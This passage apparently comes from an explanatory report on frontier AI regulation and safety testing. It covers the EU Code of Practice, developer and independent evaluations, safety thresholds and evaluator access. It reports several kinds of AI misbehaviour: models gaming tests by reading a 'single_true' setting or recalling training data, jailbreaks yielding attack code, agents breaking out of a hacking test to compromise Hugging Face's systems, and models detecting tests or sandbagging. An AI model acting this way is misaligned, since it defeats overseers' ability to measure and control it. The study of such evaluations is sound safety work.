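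| Assessment of the company's framework | Every six months | Every 12 months, or sooner if there is reason to doubt it |

Providers also still have to update a separate document, the model report, at least every six months for their most capable models, unless the model hasn't changed, a more capable one will replace it within a month, or it is at least as safe as a suitable reference model. The second draft drew 336 submissions, so nobody can attribute these changes to a single lobbying paper. But the drafters did not accept that paper's main argument on reporting, that companies should report only when they judge that risks have changed.

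### What signing means, and what the chairs left to the Commission

A provider can rely on the Code to show that it complies with the Act, but signing doesn't bring the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard does. The second and third drafts stated that following the Code would not be conclusive evidence of compliance, and described the Code as a possible bridge until harmonised standards for general-purpose models exist. Providers that don't sign must still comply with the Act but can use other appropriate methods to do so, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

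Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that X signed only the safety and security chapter and Meta did not sign at all. X must therefore show in some other way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties, and Meta must do so for all its duties. Companies can reject the Code's methods, but the AI Office must then assess the arguments of each company that does so separately.

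The chairs and vice-chairs of the safety chapter published a statement with the final text, listing what the Commission still had to do. They wanted regular reviews of the Code, for example every two years, with emergency updates in very rare cases. In the meantime, the AI Office should keep issuing guidance on how to comply. They also wanted the Commission to clarify which models the duties covered, open a channel for whistleblowers, and create a unit to follow developments at the frontier, since that was "nobody's job". Most concretely, they supported expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200.

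A year later, the safety team had 38 people and the regulation and compliance team 34, according to Soares. The Commission had proposed another 38 posts for the AI Office, subject to the 2027 budget. Without enough specialists, the office will struggle to write the continuing guidance that the chairs expected.

Companies can also consult guidance on the Code itself, which explains how to comply with the Act. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, 15 months after the Code, covers a single commitment, on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. It analyses the commitment's wording, context and purpose, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and provides a checklist.

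### Guidelines, voluntary guidance and decrees

The Commission's own officials can also write guidelines that explain the Act. In April 2025 the Commission opened a month-long consultation on which companies count as providers of general-purpose models, and it published the guidelines in July. They cover what happens when one company modifies another's model, a question the Code's drafters had left to the AI Office. As a rule of thumb, the company making the change becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Such guidelines show companies how the Commission intends to apply the law, but they don't bind the Court of Justice, which can interpret the Act differently.

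In the United States, the best-known guidance comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. It published its *AI Risk Management Framework* in January 2023, after about 18 months of drafts, workshops and public comments from more than 240 organisations. The framework groups its suggested activities under four headings (govern, map, measure and manage) but explicitly leaves organisations to decide how much risk to tolerate.

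NIST's framework is voluntary, but laws can give such guidance legal weight. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety frameworks. A Texas law in force since January 2026 gives a defence to companies that discover their own violations through an internal review and substantially comply with NIST's guidance on generative AI or a similar framework. The guidance can also change with the government. In July 2025, the White House's *AI Action Plan* called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its framework.

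South Korea set the details more directly, through a government decree. Its AI Basic Act, which the National Assembly passed in December 2024, requires developers to assess and reduce the risks of AI systems trained with computing power above a threshold. The act left the threshold to an enforcement decree, a binding regulation that the government can adopt without another vote in parliament. The science ministry drafted the decree and took public comments for about 40 days in late 2025. The final version set the threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure, and took effect with the law on 22 January 2026. The ministry also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

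| Document | Who wrote it | Time taken | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU standard EN 18286 | Experts in JTC 21 | Almost 41 months from request to legal effect | Presumption of conformity |
| EU Code of Practice | Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs | Nine months | Voluntary, but signatories can use it to demonstrate compliance |
| EU guidelines on general-purpose models | Commission officials | About three months from consultation to publication | Not binding on courts |
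| NIST framework | Agency staff | About 18 months | None by itself, but other laws can refer to it |
| South Korean decree | Science ministry | About 13 months after parliament passed the law | Binding |

The Korean decree took much less time to produce than the European standard, and it is the only binding text of the five. But the comparison is unfair to the standard, because a computing threshold is easier to write than a method for managing the quality of any AI system. The Korean law leaves the detailed steps for assessing and reducing risks to a further notice from the science ministry.

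### What "appropriate" and "state of the art" require

The Code took nine months to draft, but it still relies on a few general terms to set much of the required standard of care. Its glossary defines three of them. "Best practice" means the methods that providers of models with systemic risk accept as the best at a given time. "State of the art" goes beyond best practice and means the forefront of research, governance and technology. "Appropriate" means suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative.

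Suppose nine of ten providers test for a dangerous ability with the same set of questions. The tenth publishes a better test, in which experts spend a month trying to get a model to complete the whole dangerous task. The question set could still count as best practice, since most of the industry accepts it, but the longer test would have a good claim to be the state of the art. The Code calls for model evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art", so the other nine would have to adopt the longer test or show that their own is as good. They have more freedom with measures that only have to be "appropriate", although under the Code's opening principles these will often have to match the state of the art too, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk.

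Judges have long faced a similar choice between what an industry does and what it could do. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held a tugboat owner liable for barges lost in a storm because its two tugs lacked working radios that could receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied such radios at the time, but the court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution. The Code's separate definition of the state of the art guards against the same problem. If best practice were the only measure, a handful of providers could keep the standard low by all following the same weak practice.

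Even so, a better test does little to raise the standard for competitors if the company that developed it keeps it private, and publishing it may raise the standard for that company too. To encourage openness, the Code counts methods that achieve equal or better safety at lower cost as advances in the state of the art. Independent researchers and government testers can also raise the standard if they have enough access to the models to develop good tests.

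In practice, the company is the first to decide what counts as "appropriate". It must keep a record of why it chose a particular best practice, state-of-the-art method or innovation, and give that record to the AI Office on request. The AI Office can disagree, and a company that is fined can take the dispute to the Court of Justice. If the AI Office never asks for the record, the company's interpretation applies.

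## Testing by the developer before release

The company that trains a large AI model is usually the first to test it for dangerous abilities, and decides what to do about the results. The first five commitments in the Code of Practice's safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, describe this work in far more detail than the AI Act does. Suppose a provider that has signed the Code is training Larch, a fictional general-purpose model more capable than any the company has sold.

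### From the first quick tests to the release decision

Testing starts while Larch is still in training. At each trigger point in its framework, such as every time the computing used in training doubles, the provider runs quick, mostly automated tests. These don't have to meet the Code's full scientific standard, because they only need to show when something has changed. If Larch suddenly gets much better at chemistry, the provider investigates further or brings the full assessment forward. It must always complete a full assessment before putting Larch on the market.

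The full assessment begins with a list of risks, which the provider compiles itself. The Code requires the list to include four risks: loss of control, large-scale hacking, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. For each risk, the provider writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. In one scenario for Larch, a science graduate with little laboratory experience tries to produce a known virus, fails, and asks the model what went wrong. "Biological risk" is too broad to test, but testers can measure how well Larch diagnoses a failed experiment.

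The testers can set exam questions, give the model whole tasks, or hire people to attack its precautions. They can also run an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without the model. The Code also requires some open-ended testing, because fixed questions can reveal only what their writers thought to look for. Under the Code, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations. The provider then estimates how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. The estimate can be numerical, such as a range of probabilities and a range of damage in euros, or a word like "moderate".

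Next, the provider compares the results with the risk tiers in its framework. The tiers must be measurable and must depend at least partly on what the model can do. Each risk must also have at least one tier that the model hasn't reached, so that the provider always has a higher threshold to watch for. The comparison has to include a safety margin for abilities that the tests missed, improvements after the assessment, and precautions that people later find ways around.

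The Code doesn't specify how large the margin should be. Suppose one of the provider's tiers begins at a score of 40% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and Larch scores 33%. After the provider released its previous model, users found prompts and tools that raised that model's score by 9 percentage points. Adding a margin of 9 points raises Larch's score to 42%, which reaches the tier, but adding 5 points raises it only to 38%. The provider chooses both the tier and the margin, though it has to justify them to the AI Office.

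In September 2023, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released the first version of its safety framework, which called for a sixfold buffer in scale between the models the company tested and the danger level. A year later, Anthropic acknowledged that it hadn't designed its tests in one risk area to establish that buffer. It dropped the figure because nobody could yet predict confidently how models' abilities would grow with scale.

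If the provider finds that Larch's risk isn't acceptable, it may not proceed with the model's further development, sale or use, so the finding can stop training as well as release. It has to withhold or restrict the model, add precautions, and then identify the risks, analyze them and compare them with its criteria again. As precautions, it could remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, filter inputs and outputs, or admit only vetted customers. Once the provider judges the remaining risk acceptable, it explains why in its model report and can release Larch.

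### What the Code expects of a test

An appendix to the Code requires full evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A test has internal validity if its result is accurate for the test setting. This requires a large enough sample and questions whose answers the model hasn't already seen. A test has external validity if its result is a good guide to how the model behaves outside the test. It is reproducible if other researchers get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

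Tests can easily lose internal validity, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the test report published with the model on 3 September, includes two examples. In one test, the model had to work out which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. OpenAI concealed that there was always exactly one right answer, but some interim versions of the model inferred it from a setting on the test computer whose name included "single_true". OpenAI discovered this by reading transcripts and has retired the test. In the other, Astra scored 100% on a hacking test that uses known software flaws, and OpenAI found that the model was recalling some old flaws from its training. OpenAI then built a second test from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended.

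Elicitation is testers' effort to bring out everything a model can do. If they do too little, a dangerous model can look harmless. Under the Code, testers must at least match the skill of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario being tested, and must give it the kinds of tools customers will give it. If a plausible attacker could retrain the model or let it try ten times, one attempt with an ordinary prompt is too weak a test. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares companies' practice with this requirement. Its examples of good effort include setting flexible limits on how much text a model may produce in hacking tests, and scoring a weapons question as a success if any of five attempts succeeds.

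Companies don't always make that effort. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under its own framework, it found that some of its tests hadn't used basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. It believed it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models.

Testers must also examine the precautions, and do so more thoroughly when the release decision depends more heavily on them. They have to find out whether the precautions work as planned, whether anyone has got around them, and how likely they are to weaken. Part of this work is testing the model with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get it to do what its developer trained it to refuse. For one part of its automated search for jailbreaks in Astra, OpenAI used computing equal to about 200,000 hours on an A100, a widely used AI chip. The search found new jailbreaks that got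 Astra to help write software attacks. OpenAI added protections against them and continued testing.

### A shorter route for models like earlier ones

Once Larch is on sale, its provider might make a smaller, cheaper version. The provider can classify the new model as "similarly safe or safer" for a given risk and skip parts of the procedure, including testing by outside evaluators. Larch can serve as the safe reference model that this comparison requires once it has passed a full assessment and the AI Office has its model report.

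The smaller version must not create any materially different risk scenario. On quick, up-to-date tests of general ability and of the dangerous ability in question, it must score no higher than Larch, except for negligible or minor differences that don't materially increase the risk. The provider must also be unaware of any other difference, such as weaker precautions, that would materially increase the risk. If Larch later loses its status as a reference because misuse has shown it to be more dangerous than the provider thought, the provider has six months to find another reference model or do the work it skipped.

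This saves effort on cheap variants, and a clearly stronger model cannot qualify. But the Code also lets companies use any model that was on the market before July 2025 as a reference, provided they know enough about it and have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. Such a model may never have gone through the Code's procedure.

### Three definitions of the same danger

The Code leaves each provider to define its own tiers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses two, High and Critical. When OpenAI introduced them in April 2025, it said that a High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm and that a Critical model could open "unprecedented new pathways" to it. The framework bars OpenAI from releasing a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A Critical model needs such safeguards during development too, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

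Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists abilities that call for stronger precautions. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each have a threshold for models that help people with limited skills or resources to make biological weapons. The wording of OpenAI's threshold comes from AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*.

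| Company | Threshold | What would count as crossing it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model can "significantly help" people with "basic technical backgrounds" make and use weapons that could be catastrophic | No fixed test or score; staff weigh all the evidence | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy |
| OpenAI | The model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats | Guide scores on four tests, plus judgement | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group |
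| Google DeepMind | The model helps people with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm | A score on an early-warning test raises an alert, and a closer review follows | Internal governance councils |

"Counterfactual" here means compared with what the same person could do without the model. OpenAI's baseline is the set of tools available in 2021. If it compared each model only with the one before, a series of small improvements could make its models very dangerous without any single release counting as meaningful help. Anthropic gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of a baseline for its higher threshold, which covers entirely new weapons.

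OpenAI's guide scores let outsiders see roughly which results would cause concern. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance, because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. Since then, its staff have had to argue that a model is far enough from a threshold. This lets the company use new evidence immediately, but outsiders can't say in advance what result would count as crossing the threshold. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different views of what makes a good risk assessment, and thinks third parties should ideally judge the assessments.

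For now, people inside each company make the decision. If Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk its competitors already create, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the risk report. The Trust is a separate body that appoints some of the directors.

### From a virology test to the release of Astra

At the High level, OpenAI is concerned about a novice who wants to produce a known biological threat. Its experts believe that one of the main obstacles is practical laboratory skill, especially knowing what to do when an experiment fails. OpenAI therefore tests whether its models, including Astra, have that knowledge.

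One test consists of 322 questions from SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks. Each question describes a laboratory problem, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements. The model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. When SecureBio gave the test to 36 virologists, they averaged 22.1%, and an expert who did better than 78% of the group scored 30.8%. OpenAI rounded this to 31% and made it the guide threshold, and Astra scored 55.8%.

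That score may understate Astra's ability, because OpenAI trains its models to refuse some biological questions, and a model may refuse a question it could answer. OpenAI therefore calculates a second score that counts refusals as correct, which gives an upper limit. It runs three other tests at this level and treats them the same way.

| Test | Guide threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
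|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The result of the third test depends on how refusals are counted. The test has 60 questions, so the threshold is 48 correct answers. Astra answered 38 correctly, which is below the threshold. It refused or avoided another 16, and counting those brings the total to 54, which is above the threshold.

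Astra therefore exceeded the threshold on three of the four tests, and OpenAI decided to treat it as High. OpenAI called this a precaution and noted that laboratory studies with real people might change the conclusion. It is reasonable to doubt that the test results carry over to laboratory work, since picking true statements about a failed experiment is much easier than carrying out an experiment.

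A High rating requires safeguards, so OpenAI tested those next. Without its surrounding filters, the model responded safely to 99.8% of requests for severe biological help, up from 94.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also became slightly more likely to refuse harmless questions. After the Safety Advisory Group made its recommendation, OpenAI's leadership determined that the safeguards were sufficient for release. The group worked from an internal report, but OpenAI has published only a summary of it. Readers can therefore check fairly closely how the virology score contributed to the High rating, but they have much less information about why leadership found the safeguards sufficient.

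### What a clean test proves

A model can get a perfect score on a safeguard test and still fail many times in use. Suppose testers send Larch 300 dangerous requests and it refuses all of them. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 4.9%. The result is therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1%, by the usual standard of 95% confidence.

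Statisticians call the shortcut for this calculation the rule of three. After *n* attempts with no failures, the highest plausible failure rate is about 3 divided by *n*. For 300 attempts, that is 1%.

| Attempts without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures this would mean in a million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |
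| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the limit, or zero. But a popular model can receive a million requests, and a test with 300 attempts cannot distinguish a model that would fail on none of those requests from one that would fail on 10,000.

The rule also assumes that the test requests resemble real ones and that each attempt is independent. Attackers break both assumptions, because they choose the requests most likely to work, and once one of them finds a jailbreak, thousands can copy it. But developers often test with unusually difficult requests, so the failure rate in ordinary use may be much lower than the measured one.

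Developers can make up for some of this uncertainty by adding layers of safeguards. If a filter blocks 99 of every 100 harmful answers the model gives, 10,000 failures become 100. That works only if the filter and the model don't fail on the same requests. OpenAI trains the two separately so that they are less likely to share weaknesses.

### Where the procedure breaks down

Tests of dangerous abilities become less useful once models saturate them, meaning that they score so close to the maximum that the results no longer distinguish one model from another. A saturated test can still show that a model is past a threshold, but not how far past. OpenAI has retired two of its older hacking tests because newer models had saturated them, and it is considering retiring two of the four biology tests above for the same reason. Anthropic warns in its policy that models may increasingly be able to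 detect that they are being tested and manipulate the result.

When a company replaces a saturated test, it also has to choose a new threshold. OpenAI introduced three new tests for the Critical level in biology in the same system card that reported Astra's results on them. It acknowledged that setting the thresholds was difficult and called its approach preliminary. It based them on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, plus a statistical baseline for one of the tests. Astra stayed below the Critical threshold on all three, and on a fourth test that OpenAI had kept from earlier models. There is no sign that OpenAI chose the thresholds to get this result. It had begun work on replacements before it tested Astra, and Astra also scored far below the thresholds on the two tests OpenAI was retiring. Still, the company that set the new thresholds also wanted to release the model.

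Another weakness is that a model can do harm before anyone considers releasing it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke out and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks to strengthen isolation and monitoring. A full assessment just before sale would have come too late to prevent this incident. The Code would have required only the lighter tests at trigger points before it happened.

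Astra had no part in the break-in, but on 7 August OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking, the company's highest threshold. One way to reach that level is to develop "functional zero-day exploits" of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. A zero-day exploit is an attack on a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet its new security rules.

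Experts then gave Astra a widely used browser and an operating system, and supervised it without offering ideas. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version of the browser without some of its usual protections, and 12 hours later it had adapted the attack to the official release. It broke the operating system's protections within 12 hours. OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical, added safeguards, and released it on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning.

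Whether these results amount to "many" systems is a matter of judgement. Irregular, an outside security company, did not see Astra successfully attack any fully hardened target. OpenAI could have cited that finding to argue for a lower rating, but it chose the more cautious interpretation and accepted delays to training and release. A threshold a company sets for itself can therefore have real effects. But OpenAI's leadership also decided that 27 days of work had made the model safe enough to sell.

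### Companies that change their own commitments

Because safety frameworks began as voluntary commitments, companies can rewrite them, and they have often done so shortly before or after a threshold became relevant. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, its required protections against theft of its more dangerous models, so that the standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it applied ASL-3 for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic said that misuse by large numbers of users was a more likely route to harm than theft by the few employees capable of it. That may well be right, but the company reached this conclusion just before the stricter requirement would have applied.

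OpenAI loosened its framework in April 2025. It had previously committed not to release any model above "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that under the new version OpenAI would consider releasing a high-risk model with appropriate precautions, and even a critical-risk model if a competitor had already released something similar. On 18 August 2026, while still assessing Astra, OpenAI announced another revision. It presents this in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) as a way to combine monitoring, alignment (making AI systems behave as their developers intend) and security across training and release. Most of the existing document dates from 2023, when its critical thresholds were still hypothetical, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The framework clearly needs updating, and OpenAI will write the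 new version itself, just after reaching its own highest threshold.

Anthropic made the most disputed change. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment, regardless of what competitors did, if it couldn't put adequate precautions in place before its models reached the next danger level. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment.

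Anthropic argues that the total risk depends on every developer. If it stopped development while others with weaker precautions continued, they would set the pace of development, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. According to Firstpost, Anthropic told reporters that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. The policy now separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it adds regular public reports on risk.

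Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations involving models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. In the first, it has or will soon have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has made a convincing case for its safety, and Anthropic's own precautions are weaker than theirs. Neither situation is likely to arise while several companies are closely matched and keep their most advanced work secret. Anthropic concedes in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell whether either applies.

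Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause because of competition, and the blogger Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outside observers believe the company broke its word. Some have concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything, and others ask why competitors should promise what Anthropic would not. Anthropic's reasoning about competition is coherent, but it applied equally in 2023, when the company made the promise, and a commitment to pause is most useful when competition makes pausing difficult.

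Two weeks before the change, Anthropic determined that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross a threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. It has since reworded its definition twice, in April and July 2026, because the threshold has been hard to define in a way staff can apply.

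Some of these promises may have little legal force. California can penalise a large developer that breaks its own safety framework, but Anthropic addresses in separate documents any requirements that differ from its policy. OpenAI (2026) likewise published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices fit California's law and the EU Code. A company could therefore weaken its best-known policy without changing the document that a regulator would enforce.

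Without the old commitment, Anthropic can still choose to pause, as it made explicit in version 3.1 of the policy in April 2026. It now says it would strongly consider pausing development or release to make its models safer, even when neither of its remaining promises to delay applies. But a promise to consider pausing is much harder to break than a promise to pause, so outsiders have little to hold the company to.

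## Testing by independent evaluators

Independent external evaluators are testers that belong neither to the developer nor to a government. They check the results behind a company's promises, which makes those promises easier to trust even though the company can rewrite them. But only the developer can provide access to an unreleased model, so it has a large say in who tests the model, what they see and how long they have.

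### From the search for an evaluator to the published report

Suppose the provider of the fictional model Larch wants outsiders to test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. The safety chapter of the Code of Practice, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, sets terms for most of the steps in such a test.

The provider starts by looking for a suitable evaluator. To count as independent, a person or organisation must not depend on the provider financially, operationally or in its management, and must reach its conclusions free from the provider's control. The evaluator must also have significant expertise in the risk, experience in testing models, and appropriate information security. If it needs to see commercial secrets, it must agree to protect them. The Code lists these signs of expertise in a testing team: a relevant PhD or equivalent research experience,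 a published test that the team designed and that others have reviewed or widely use, and three years' work in the field.

The Code exempts models that count as "similarly safe or safer". It also excuses a provider that searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified those it identified, but still failed to appoint one. A provider that uses this second exemption must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether Larch's risk is acceptable.

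Next, the two sides negotiate a contract that covers confidentiality and publication. In a survey of AI companies, the Future of Life Institute (2025) listed several possible arrangements. The evaluator may publish freely once the model is released, or only after the company has reviewed and perhaps redacted the text. Alternatively, the company may commit in advance to reprinting an independent report in full, or publish the report itself after a review.

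The Code then requires the provider to supply adequate access, information, time and other resources. Where appropriate, access includes the model's written reasoning, its internal calculations and the version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators using that version are less likely to underestimate the model's abilities because it refuses to answer, as Astra did in OpenAI's biology tests. The information can include the system prompt (the model's standing instructions), relevant training data and earlier test results. The provider must also pay for enough computing and engineering help to find software faults that would make the model look weaker than it is. It may not store or analyse the evaluator's questions or the model's answers without express permission.

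The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations, not as a fixed minimum, so a provider can argue that a particular test needs less. A public call of 20 business days followed by 20 business days of testing takes eight weeks, plus the time spent negotiating in between. Larch's provider therefore has to start looking for evaluators at least two months before the planned release.

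The provider tells the AI Office in its model report why it chose this evaluator and what access and resources it provided. It can instead arrange for the evaluator to send the access details directly. The provider must also include any available report by the evaluator, as far as confidentiality duties and the evaluator's control over publication allow.

Once Larch is on sale, Measure 3.5 of the Code requires the provider to admit further evaluators free of charge, unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer. They must be able to test the most capable version on the market and the matching version with the fewest safeguards, and to read the reasoning of both where it is available. The provider may not take legal or technical action against them for testing the model or publishing what they find. In return, evaluators must not intentionally:

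- disrupt the service without permission
- access or use confidential user data in breach of EU law
- endanger public safety
- use their findings to threaten anyone.

They must also follow the company's procedure for disclosing weaknesses. The procedure cannot hold up publication for more than 30 business days after the company learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because publication would materially increase the risk.

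The ban on retaliation and the 30-day limit protect people who test a model after its release. The Code's rules on outside testing before release contain neither, so an evaluator who finds something alarming in Larch a week before launch has to rely on its contract for protection. Yet publishing the finding before launch could do the most to change the company's decision.

### What different levels of access can reveal

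The Code doesn't specify when access is adequate. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels, each combining access to the model, information about it and time to evaluate it. They match these levels to the Code's three standards for what is "appropriate": best practice, the state of the art, and methods more innovative than the state of the art.

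With black-box access, evaluators can send the model requests and read its answers but cannot see its internal calculations. Grey-box access lets them see some of those calculations and retrain the model on their own data. White-box access gives them everything, including the signals developers use to adjust a model during training.

| Level | What the evaluator gets | What it can reveal | What it may miss |
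|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black-box access, including a version without safety training; the system prompt; how well the safety filters perform; at least 20 business days | Obvious weaknesses and dangerous abilities that good prompting brings out | Hidden behaviour, some jailbreaks, and backdoors (secret triggers that change how a model behaves) |
| 2 | Level 1 plus retraining, the probabilities of possible next words, the filters' responses, and the methods behind the company's own tests | Abilities that safety training has only covered up, and more accurate estimates of how often the model fails | Behaviour that shows up only in the model's full internal calculations |
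| 3 | Level 2 plus white-box access, full internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data; more than 20 business days | Signs that a model is deliberately underperforming, and errors in the company's own tests | Not yet known for closed models, because outside evaluators had not tried it on one |

The probabilities at level 2 help evaluators detect rare responses. Suppose Larch normally refuses a certain dangerous request but begins its answer with "Sure" once in every 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who sends the request 300 times has a 74% chance (0.999^300) of never seeing this. An evaluator who can read the probability of each possible first word sees the 0.1% probability of "Sure" after one attempt.

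More of one kind of access doesn't necessarily make up for a lack of another. Evaluators with a complete description of the training data may still need white-box access to find a backdoor, and three days is too short to make use of a thousand pages of internal reports. Charnock and colleagues consider level 2 "clearly within reach" for the most advanced developers, because it is unlikely to pose significant security risks and existing technical and legal safeguards can probably deal with any that remain.

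The levels are the researchers' own interpretation of the Code, and the AI Office could interpret it differently. The researchers also used only public information about what companies provide. But the levels give evaluators and companies something specific to negotiate over. An evaluator can ask for level 2 and report that it received level 1, which is more informative than reporting only that access was limited.

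### How much access evaluators have had

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests whether AI models deceive their developers, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025, according to Charnock and colleagues. Even the lowest level of access in Charnock and colleagues' scheme calls for about four times as long. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design a new test, adapt an old one or rerun a test that failed for technical reasons. If they find nothing, readers can't easily tell whether the model was harmless or the evaluators were rushed. Other evaluators had more time. When the Future of Life Institute asked companies about the longest continuous access they had given before a release, one reported more than three weeks and another more than two.

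Independent evaluators continued to test models before release in 2026. METR, the nonprofit that published the template for safety frameworks, released summaries of its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September. In a larger change, evaluators began to examine companies as well as models. For a review in October 2025, METR used Anthropic's internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assessed an unredacted version of the report that Anthropic had shared on 3 March, and came out nine days later. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* drew on five passages missing from the public version of another Anthropic report, and on answers to more than two dozen questions.

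METR also tested the systems companies use to monitor their own AI agents. One of its employees spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system, and another spent three weeks on OpenAI's with a colleague from Redwood Research. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. In a separate pilot, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It opens with a statement that, except where the text notes otherwise, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers need that assurance from someone who has seen the unredacted version.

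Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons for evaluators to examine more than the finished model. A model can cause harm long before release, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. The danger depends partly on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. A model may also recognise that it is being tested.

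### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge on 12 September. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the arrangement had started, with METR as the first evaluator. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment, a workspace and internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, as Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) points out, but it can require narrow redactions of sensitive material.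 Its other evaluators, which include SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations, each covering a different subject. They may publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| Evaluator and host | What it examines | Terms of publication |
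|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | The company's risk assessments, with employee-like access for six people | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice; six people for four months | Two public reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
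| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward); a further test of its monitoring is planned | OpenAI's general terms |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour; six weeks from early December | Transluce controls the text; OpenAI may request redactions; no results on models used only inside the company |
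| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Goodfire will publish some findings, but mainly serves OpenAI's researchers |

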